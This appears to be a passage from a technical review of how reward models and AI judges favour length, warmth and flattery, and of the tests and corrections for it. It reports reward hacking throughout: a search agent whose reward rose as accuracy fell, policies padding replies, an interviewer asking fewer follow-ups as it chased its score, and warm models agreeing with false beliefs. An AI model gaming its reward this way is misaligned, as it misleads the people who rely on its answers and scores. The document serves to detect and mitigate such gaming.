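### Perhaps users want warmth and detail

The main objection to reading Arena's results as a failure of measurement is that voters may be getting what they want. Someone learning to code may need every step of an explanation, someone who has had a bad day may prefer a kind reply to a dry one, and someone who types "Roast me" wants sarcasm. On this view, length and tone are part of a good answer, and style control wrongly discounts them.

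Arena's data can't rule out the possibility that longer answers win only because they tend to contain more relevant facts. Suppose voters care only about those facts, a one-standard-deviation advantage in facts adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, and differences in facts and length correlate at 0.7. A regression that includes length but not facts will then give length a coefficient of about 0.34, more than the 0.249 that LMSYS found, even though padding would win no votes. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. LMArena makes the same point about positive tone and quality.

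Votes collected in a more natural setting have the same limitation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes from people who compare two replies during their ordinary chats. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other reply won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

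Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that a delay may make a reply seem more carefully considered, but adds that a variable omitted from the regression could explain the pattern. Either explanation could also apply to the preference for longer replies.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of padding on votes from the effect of information. Researchers could take one reply, add filler or cheerful phrases without changing its facts, and randomly show voters either the original or the padded version. If the padded versions won more votes, the padding would be the cause. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

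Even then, the votes would not show whether voters had chosen the more informative reply. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may not notice that a friendly answer is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can make wrong answers more common. To learn which reply was more informative, someone would have to check the facts in both separately from the vote.

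## Diagnostic tests for a metric that no longer tracks information

Checking facts by hand is slow, so developers can start with faster tests. They can plot a few numbers during training, rewrite replies to see what raises the score, and adjust comparisons for length. They can then ask people to check a sample. Each test can miss a failure that another would catch.

### Plotting features against a hidden outcome

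A developer can save copies of the model during training and have each copy answer the same prompts. The developer then plots the reward, the average answer length, and the average use of first-person pronouns and emotional words alongside an outcome that training never uses, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. If the reward and these features keep rising while the outcome stalls or falls, the reward may no longer track information.

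Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes such a case in a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers. Its reward added points for correct answers and for answers that matched the retrieved text, and subtracted them for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. At step 500, the reward was rising and the agent gave exactly the correct answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. At step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%.

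Length alone might have given a late warning. Verma records that length grew sharply at step 1,302, about 300 steps after the drop in accuracy was visible. Doubling the length limit did not stop the collapse from returning at step 1,416.

The hidden test must also have enough questions. With 36 per checkpoint, a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. With 500, the same fall is about 2.6 standard errors.

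In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) automated a similar comparison for games and control tasks. One of their detectors computes the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 time steps and raises an alarm when the correlation drops more than 0.5 below its expected level. Their six detectors together caught 81.7% of the episodes that experts had labelled as reward hacking, and about one alarm in five was false.

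An alarm on the correlation between length and informativeness can miss uniform padding, which leaves the correlation unchanged. It can also give a false alarm when all the replies are long and good. The developer therefore also needs to plot the averages of both.

Trend monitoring only covers features that someone thought to plot. Wang and colleagues make this point about length in their April 2026 survey of reward hacking, and add that KL divergence is too general to detect what such monitoring misses. A policy can adopt a flattering tone without changing its KL divergence much. They also warn that a diagnostic can become a target if developers use it to decide when to stop training. Choosing the checkpoint with the best hidden score is a mild form of best-of-n selection, so the final evaluation needs fresh questions.

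### Tokens per correct answer

When answers are right or wrong, one ratio combines length and accuracy:

tokens per correct answer = tokens in all answers ÷ number of correct answers

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports token counts for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematical problems. The model's 1,858 correct answers averaged 3,204 tokens, and its 142 wrong answers averaged 10,436. The wrong answers were 7% of the attempts but accounted for 20% of the tokens. Including the wrong answers, the model used about 4,000 tokens per correct answer.

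If the number of tokens per correct answer climbs on a fixed set of problems, the extra text is not producing correct answers at the old rate. *CARE* (2026), a training method for models that reason about videos, plots the inverse of this ratio, accuracy per thousand tokens, next to reward and length. It is unrelated to the empathy method of the same name.

The number of tokens per correct answer can also fall while a model becomes less accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time in 3,000 tokens uses about 3,330 tokens per correct answer. One that is right 60% of the time in 1,500 tokens uses 2,500, but makes four times as many mistakes. Developers therefore need to plot accuracy separately. For a survey chatbot, the closest equivalent is words per relevant fact, which requires someone to identify the facts.

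### Rewriting answers to isolate style and facts

Because trends do not show which feature raises the score, a rewrite test changes one feature at a time. The tester first adds padding or emotional words without changing the facts, then removes the facts while keeping the style.

Here are three versions of the tutoring answer, scored with AURA's formula:

- **Original:** "The tutoring centre closes at five and evening labs end at six."
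- **Same facts, more style:** "I have to say that I think the tutoring centre closes at five and evening labs end at six, which is horrible."
- **Same style, no useful facts:** "I have to say that I think the place closes at some point and other things end later on, which is horrible."

| Version | Words | Pronouns | Emotion score | Specificity | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
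| Same facts, more style | 22 | 2 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Same style, no useful facts | 22 | 2 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.47 |

As before, this assumes that GPT-4o finds all three kinds of detail in the original and none in the vague version. The vague answer outscores the original because the added style raises Q by 0.39, while removing the facts lowers it by 0.25.

A learned reward model has no simple formula to inspect, so the tester needs many rewritten replies, usually from a language model. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to lengthen the worse of two replies by about 50%, using only redundant phrasing, restatements and elaborations of existing points, and leaves the better reply alone. If an AI judge then switches to preferring the worse reply, the padding probably changed its verdict.

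A judge that gave every reply the same score would pass this test, so a test that removes facts is also needed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs changes that should not affect the score, such as new formatting, with changes that should, such as rewriting a good reply so that it clearly breaks the scoring rules. *MAWILE* (2026) describes a related test, FBI, which inserts known faults into replies to check whether judges detect them. Developers can repeat such tests during training. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a later method in which Shihab and colleagues compare how much the score changes in response to formatting and to damaged content, and flag checkpoints where gains come from gaming the score.

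### Why RATE rewrites each text twice

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others. When lengthening a reply, it may also fix typos or tidy the formatting, so the score reflects those changes as well as the length. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each text twice.

Suppose being long adds *a* to a reply's score and the rewriter's tidying adds *c*. For a reply that starts out long, the two methods give:

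one rewrite: long original − short rewrite = a − c

two rewrites: long rewrite of the short rewrite − short rewrite = (a + c) − c = a

RATE rewrites each reply twice and compares the two rewrites, so the rewriter's tidying affects both texts and cancels out. If a reply starts out short, RATE compares a long rewrite with a second rewrite that is short again. It then averages the results over all the replies.

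Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that should have almost no effect on the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes it look as if an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of averages both moved away from zero.

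On widely used reward models, simple comparisons showed a much larger effect of length than RATE did, and a smaller effect of sentiment. Some apparent length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short replies in the test data. A developer who relied on simple comparisons could also underestimate how much a positive tone raises the score. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice for RATE costs roughly $60.

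RATE assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens a reply and drop them when it shortens one, and those changes don't cancel. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives gained explanations when GPT-4o made it longer. Instructions that allow only redundant phrasing should reduce this problem, but someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites.

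Testing emotion poses a different problem, because some texts have no clear sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "frustratingly square". A low score for that sentence could result from its oddness rather than its sentiment.

RATE also measures only what a reward model responds to, and a policy trained on that model may exploit something else. Testers should therefore rewrite replies from the current policy as well as those in the original test set, which may lack the padding the policy has learned to write.

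### Win rates at equal length

Developers often compare models by win rate. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, uses an AI judge to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' replies were equally long.

They fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

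P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so lengthening a reply that is already much longer than the baseline's has little effect.

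Dubois and colleagues calculate the corrected score by setting the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's replies are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts a win rate of 72% with the length term and 55% without it.

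To test the correction, they asked models to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The win rates were:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
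| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Corrected | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Changing the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41.4 points and its corrected score by 9.7. The correction worked less well for some other models. Claude 2.1's score range narrowed only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's widened slightly, although it shrank relative to the model's average score. Some of the remaining range may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise can leave out useful information.

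The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Since Arena's voters also prefer long replies, this suggests that the AI judge had a stronger bias toward them.

Like style control on Arena, the correction can remove credit that longer replies deserve. It also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's replies to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, more than three times the uncorrected 3.7%.

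Length control is now built into Arena-Hard-v2, another automatic benchmark. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that it lowered one model's score from 20.40 to 17.30, although the replies and the judge's verdicts stayed the same. The choice of adjustment can also decide which model wins. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rechecked AlpacaEval comparisons twice, once with a logistic adjustment and once using only replies within 25% of the baseline's length. In one comparison judged by Claude Haiku, Google's Flash-Lite model won on the replies of similar length, but the larger Flash model won under the logistic adjustment. A ranking that holds under only one adjustment is weak evidence of better content.

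### Counting relevant facts without knowing the source

An independent outcome is a measure of what the reader needed that doesn't use the metric under test. For a survey chatbot, a developer can sample answers from before and after optimisation, remove anything that identifies the version, and shuffle them. Two people then count the facts in each answer that bear on the university's question, counting a repeated fact once. Both people count the facts in some of the same answers to check whether they agree.

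Suppose the university randomly assigns 1,600 students to an old and a new version of its chatbot and samples one answer from each. The results, scored with AURA's formula and with every answer below the caps, might be:

| Average per answer | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score, Q | 0.50 | 0.60 | +20% |
| Words | 20 | 26 | +30% |
| First-person pronouns | 1.5 | 1.8 | +20% |
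| Emotion score | 0.50 | 0.61 | +22% |
| Specificity score | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0% |
| Relevant facts, coded blind | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Words per relevant fact | 13.3 | 17.3 | +30% |

The university can conclude that the new version raised the score by 20% without a matching rise in relevant facts. If facts per answer have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −10% to +10%, so a 20% rise in facts is unlikely. With 200 answers per version, the interval would widen to about ±20%, and the university could not rule out that facts had risen as much as the score.

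The university has no reason to treat the higher score as a gain in information. But the table does not show that length and facts have become unrelated, because longer answers within each version may still contain more facts. It also does not show that the new version is worse, because students may have felt more comfortable or explained the same facts more clearly.

Blind coding hides the chatbot's name but not an answer's length or tone, so a coder who gives an overall impression may still favour a long, heartfelt answer. Counting specific facts limits that effect but can miss the value of an explanation that connects them.

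### A report card for AI interviewers

*InterviewPlayground* automates some of this checking. Its report card has ten measures, three of them about what participants said. One of those three, relevant volume, is the relevance-times-length total described earlier, so padding a relevant answer still raises it.

The other two measures are harder to raise with filler. Coverage is the share of planned subtopics that a participant's answers address, so repeating a point about a subtopic already covered does not raise it. The third measure counts answers that directly address a research question but fall outside the planned subtopics, so it can capture useful information that the plan did not anticipate. Because it counts answers rather than distinct ideas, repeating the same unexpected point over several turns could raise it.

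*InterviewPlayground* tested five AI interviewers on three topics, with 450 people and with simulated participants. Average scores from the real and simulated interviews correlated at 0.95 for coverage, 0.90 for novel answers and 0.74 for relevant volume. Each correlation is based on only 15 pairs of studies, and the 95% interval for relevant volume runs from 0.37 to 0.91.

Reading transcripts revealed a problem that a word count would miss. The researchers read the interviews with the worst experience ratings, given by participants in the human studies and by an AI judge in the simulated ones. In both, the most common failure was repetitive questioning. One person objected, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". The interviewer with the best coverage and the most relevant material asked specific questions about every subtopic and followed up when an answer lacked detail.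 AURA asked this kind of follow-up question less often as it optimized for its score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers of both the people and the simulated participants, which may have inflated the correlations, because if it overrates long answers, it does so in both settings. The people rated comfort and overall experience themselves, and these two measures had the lowest correlations, at 0.60 and 0.67. That fits the concern about a shared judge, although feelings may simply be harder to simulate. However, the researchers checked several of the judge's other ratings against three human experts and found moderate agreement.

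### AI judges with the same bias

An AI judge's scores are not an independent outcome if they rise with the same surface features as the reward. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that training on AI feedback passes on the judge's blind spots. If the reward model and the judge both give padded responses higher scores, a policy that pads will improve on both, and their agreement adds little evidence. A second AI judge helps only if its errors differ from the first one's.

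Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this overlap in four reward models and three AI judges. They used RATE's double rewrites to produce pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The AI judges preferred the flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. Both kinds of model also favoured vague replies more than people did, so a judge could miss the loss of specific facts.

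The result for length is less clear because some rewrites changed the content. In the paper's example, the short reply lists three benefits of exercise, and the longer one adds a recommended daily duration and mentions the hormone cortisol. Someone who preferred the longer reply might have wanted the extra information.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a similar gap for formatting. Two people preferred replies with headings and lists to plain prose 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges did so 73–97% of the time. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from two people and 30 pairs of replies.

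Judges can also become less reliable as replies grow, even if they don't favour length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets and found that accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets but not on the other three. A judge that works well on short replies may therefore do worse on the longer ones that training produces.

Developers can run the rewrite tests on the judge and have people assess the same pairs. A strong preference for one style is not necessarily an error, because people may share it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models heavily favoured lists but disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs used to test this. A shared preference can still be a bias, however. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies had a list, human annotators chose it 65.5%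 of the time. Agreement with people does not show that the replies with lists were more informative, so developers would also have to check the facts.

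## Experiments that correct the reward for length

When tests show that a reward model favours long replies, the simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount for every character:

corrected reward = reward − 0.001 × characters

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that this penalty works much better for some reward models than others, because their scores are on different scales. When they used reward models to rank 184 chatbots, the penalty barely changed one reward model's ranking and lowered another's correlation with a length-adjusted GPT-4 ranking from 0.89 to 0.72. Researchers have therefore looked for more precise corrections to the training data, the reward model or its finished scores.

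### Pairs that separate content from length

Developers can use rewritten replies for training as well as for testing. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini write versions that kept the meaning but changed the length, and others that kept the length but dropped details or changed facts. A classifier then filtered out rewrites that changed the property they were meant to keep.

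They started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred reply was clearly longer. For each pair, they checked how often a reference reward model reversed its verdict when only the length of a reply changed:

flip ratio = reversed verdicts ÷ all comparisons

A pair with six reversals in ten rewrites has a ratio of 0.6. Kim and colleagues counted any pair above 0.5 as length-biased, and 47% of the sample met that threshold. The share would probably be lower in preference data as a whole, because they picked pairs in which the longer reply won.

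Suppose the reference model prefers a long reply, A, to a short one, B, but switches to B once A's filler is removed. The new training data includes the trimmed A paired with B, with B labeled as better. It also includes A paired with an equally long version that lacks some of its details, with A labeled as better. This method produced about 412,000 training examples. No person confirmed that B was better, so the labels can repeat the reference model's other mistakes.

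Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter reply. It matched 49% of these votes, compared with 25% for the original model. Random guessing would match 50%, so the retraining removed a harmful preference for longer replies, but the model showed no skill at recognising good short ones. On RewardBench, a standard set of paired replies, it averaged 50.6%, also about chance.

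The policies trained on these reward models differed much more. All of them started from the same fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, and an AI judge compared their replies with those of Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN, an earlier correction | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
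| Original, retrained on the new pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The last policy wrote replies about half as long as the second and still won more often before any adjustment for length. The ODIN policy was just as brief but won far less often, so brevity alone does not explain this result. Oddly, a reward model that scored near chance on RewardBench trained the best policy. The pairs with missing details may have helped it detect faults that are common in this small model's replies but rare in the benchmark.

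### A second head that absorbs length

ODIN changes the reward model instead of the data. A reward model normally ends in a single layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of a reply into one number. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave it a quality head and a length head. Training fits the sum of their two scores to people's preferences and also minimises

length loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

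This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, which encourages them to use different parts of the representation. During training, the length head can account for the raters' preference for long replies, which the quality head would otherwise have to learn. Developers then discard the length head and use only the quality score in reinforcement learning.

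Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by people. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy on held-out preferences also fell, from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The preference for length did not disappear from individual choices, however. Raters had preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs. The reward models' accuracy on each kind of pair shows how often they picked the longer reply:

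ordinary model: 0.66 × 86.8% + 0.34 × (100% − 39.3%) = 78%

ODIN: 0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × (100% − 45.4%) = 73%

ODIN still chose the longer reply more often than the raters did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length across the test set.

The researchers compared trained policies whose replies had similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for long text could not decide the result. Eight students preferred the ODIN policies to policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The students' guidelines listed brevity among the qualities to value.

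Later corrections of this kind have not always achieved such a low correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468 on another benchmark, the lowest of the methods it compared.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

ODIN's loss uses a correlation that measures only straight-line relationships. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first learn what shape the bias has. They train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, they retrain the reward model with

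loss = preference loss + |correlation(reward, reward predicted from length)|

During this last stage the two models alternate, each training for eight steps at a time, so the small network can adjust to the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to 100 tokens, rose more slowly from 100 to 200, and showed no clear trend beyond 200. A fixed penalty per token would keep subtracting points beyond 200 tokens, where extra length no longer raised the reward.

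Zhao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies:

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred reply longer | Preferred reply shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| Curve fitting | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

Curve fitting nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of pair but lowered overall accuracy by 1.8 points. When each reward model chose the best of eight replies, the average length of the chosen reply fell from 170 tokens with the ordinary model to 146 with curve fitting. The win rate rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, or from 70.3% to 72.8% after adjustment for length. ODIN chose even shorter replies, averaging 123 tokens, but they won slightly less often. Differences in win rate this small could be due to chance.

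### Subtracting the trend from finished scores

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that

reward = calibrated reward + bias(length)

and estimate the bias from the rewards of other replies of similar length. Their preferred version uses local regression. For each length, it fits a line in which replies of nearby lengths count most, and it reduces the influence of outliers.

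A single straight line is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose four replies have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and rewards of 1.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The average length is 250 words and the average reward is 2.25, so the least-squares line is

slope = Σ (length − 250)(reward − 2.25) ÷ Σ (length − 250)² = 250 ÷ 50,000 = 0.005

expected reward = 1.0 + 0.005 × length

The corrected score is the reward minus the expected reward:

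| Reply | Words | Reward | Expected reward | Corrected score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 300 | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 400 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

Reply A moves from third to first because it scores further above what its length predicts than any other reply does.

Local regression raised the RewardBench accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss about 1. Local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. Local regression needs no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

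Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose the preference pairs for direct preference optimisation. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, calibrating the scores raised the length-adjusted win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and cut average length from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The fixed penalty raised the win rate to 50.0%, so most of the gain did not require local regression.

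### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model's internal representation of a reply, a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They collect hidden states for verbose and concise versions of correct answers to the same questions, and find the direction that separates the two groups:

p = (average verbose state − average concise state), scaled to length 1

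corrected state = state − (p · state) × p

The subtraction removes the state's component along p. If the final layer multiplies the state by weights w, the score changes by −(p · state)(p · w), so the correction is large only when the reply's state has a large component along p and the reward model gives that direction weight.

The test used school mathematics problems, for which correctness is easy to check. For each problem, the reward model had to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171 and the verbose correct answers 477. Accuracy before and after the correction was:

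| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model looked accurate on verbose answers only because it scored longer answers higher. It could not distinguish a concise correct answer from a wrong one, and removing the length bias did not change that.

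The four newer models had the opposite problem and often preferred a wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this curation went too far. The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four and changed little on concise answers. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions, so errors it introduced may explain a few of the low scores.

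The results for AllenAI-Llama-8B also show why a lower correlation with length is not always an improvement. The model penalised verbosity in the mathematics test, but on RewardBench 2, a broader and harder collection, its scores had a positive correlation with length (0.37), which the correction raised to 0.44. Longer replies in that collection may contain more of what people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* found that calibration sometimes strengthens the link with length in a different test, selection among replies to a single prompt.

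### Whether to remove length at all

Calibration by local regression assumes that long replies are, on average, no better than short ones. If half the slope in the worked example reflected useful detail, the right correction would subtract only half of each expected reward. The scores would then be 1.05 for A, 0.60 for B, 1.15 for C and 1.70 for D, which restores the original ranking. Huang and colleagues include a setting for partial correction, but one cannot determine from lengths and rewards alone how much of the slope is bias.

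Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right amount depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want more text than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head, like ODIN, but keeps both:

reward = quality score + weight(question) × length score

The model learns the weight from the question. On WebGPT's comparisons of long answers, the results were:

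| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, "length-sensitive" pairs | Errors, "length-neutral" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Question-dependent | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Blanket removal lowered accuracy by between three and four points here, while the adaptive method raised it by one. GPT-4o also compared the resulting policies with one trained on the ordinary reward model. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, although its replies were about 13% shorter. The ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%.

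The error rates for the two kinds of pair are weaker evidence than they seem. Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected replies, so a "length-sensitive" pair is apparently little more than one in which the longer reply was preferred. Any model that stops favouring length will make more errors on such pairs, whether or not the question calls for a long answer.

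The loss of accuracy also varies. ODIN lost 4.3 points on WebGPT, 0.9 in its developers' test, and 0.5 in Zhao and colleagues' test, where it had removed little of the bias. All three tests measure accuracy as agreement with raters. If raters sometimes chose a reply because it looked thorough, a reward model that ignores length will match their choices less often, even when it scores quality more accurately.

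Supporters of full removal often rely on length-adjusted win rates, which can discount useful detail and so tend to favour methods that shorten replies. It is more convincing when unadjusted win rates rise as replies get shorter, because AI judges usually score longer text higher. Kim and colleagues found that the win rate rose four points when replies were half as long. This is good evidence that much of the original length was useless, but it doesn't show that length never matters.

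Data from Zhao and colleagues suggest that fully removing the effect of length can overcorrect. Raters preferred the longer reply in about 59% of pairs that differed in length. The ordinary reward model chose the longer reply in 64% of these pairs and the corrected model in 55%, by the same calculation as for ODIN. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether people's preferences are entirely independent of length.

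When a user sets a length limit, length is part of quality. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore objects to forcing a separation between the two. The researchers first showed that some reward models depend little on the question. When they replaced every question with the words "empty prompt", one model's accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.2%.

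Their method keeps the reply fixed and changes the question. A preferred reply of 120 words should score lower if the question adds "in 50 words or less" than if it sets no limit. A rejected reply should score higher if the question adds a limit that the reply meets. The reward model learns to treat length as a requirement that only some questions contain.

Cai and colleagues then tested quality on pairs in which the better reply was longer half the time and shorter half the time. With one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 59.3% for ordinary training, 67.6% for ODIN and 73.1% for their method. The method covers only the length limits that users state, so it doesn't address the unstated needs that concern Bu and colleagues. It also roughly doubles the number of training pairs.

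On balance, these experiments support removing the reward for padding that adds no content. They give much less support for eliminating the correlation between reward and length across all questions.

### What carries over to self-disclosure and emotional words

AURA's formula is public, so nobody has to estimate how much it rewards pronouns or emotional words. Its developers can change the weights directly. Lowering the caps alone would not be enough, because the padded answer about the tutoring centre scored 0.72 without exceeding any cap.

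A penalty for excess requires an estimate of the right amount. *AffectGPT-RL* could penalize redundant lists of emotions by comparing each list with the number of emotions that annotators had named, but no such number exists for a survey answer. Penalizing every "I" would lower the score of a student who writes "I felt excluded when my group met without me", even though a university may need that kind of report.

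Calibration works with any feature a program can count. Huang and colleagues applied it to headings, lists and bold text, and RewardBench accuracy rose by 1.9 points on average. A developer could fit a learned reward to VADER scores in the same way and subtract the trend. But students with serious problems may use more emotional words and have more to report, and the correction would then lower the reward for some of the most useful answers.

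Correcting for pronouns and length together is even harder, because their scores correlated at 0.86 in AURA's data. In an ordinary regression, this correlation makes the standard error of each slope about twice as large as it would be if the scores were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 1.96).

Counterfactual pairs for emotional language would need the same facts with and without that language, and the same language with and without the facts. Kim and colleagues mention tone as a possible extension. Emotional language is harder to separate from information than length is, because in "I was afraid to report it" the fear is part of the information.

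Removing a direction from the hidden state has worked for one feature of wording besides length, the expression of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered reward models' accuracy by about 23 points on average, and the correction eliminated nearly all of that loss.

The correction failed for agreement with users. On one set of questions, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Emotional warmth could be similarly hard to isolate, because the warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues also agreed more with false beliefs.

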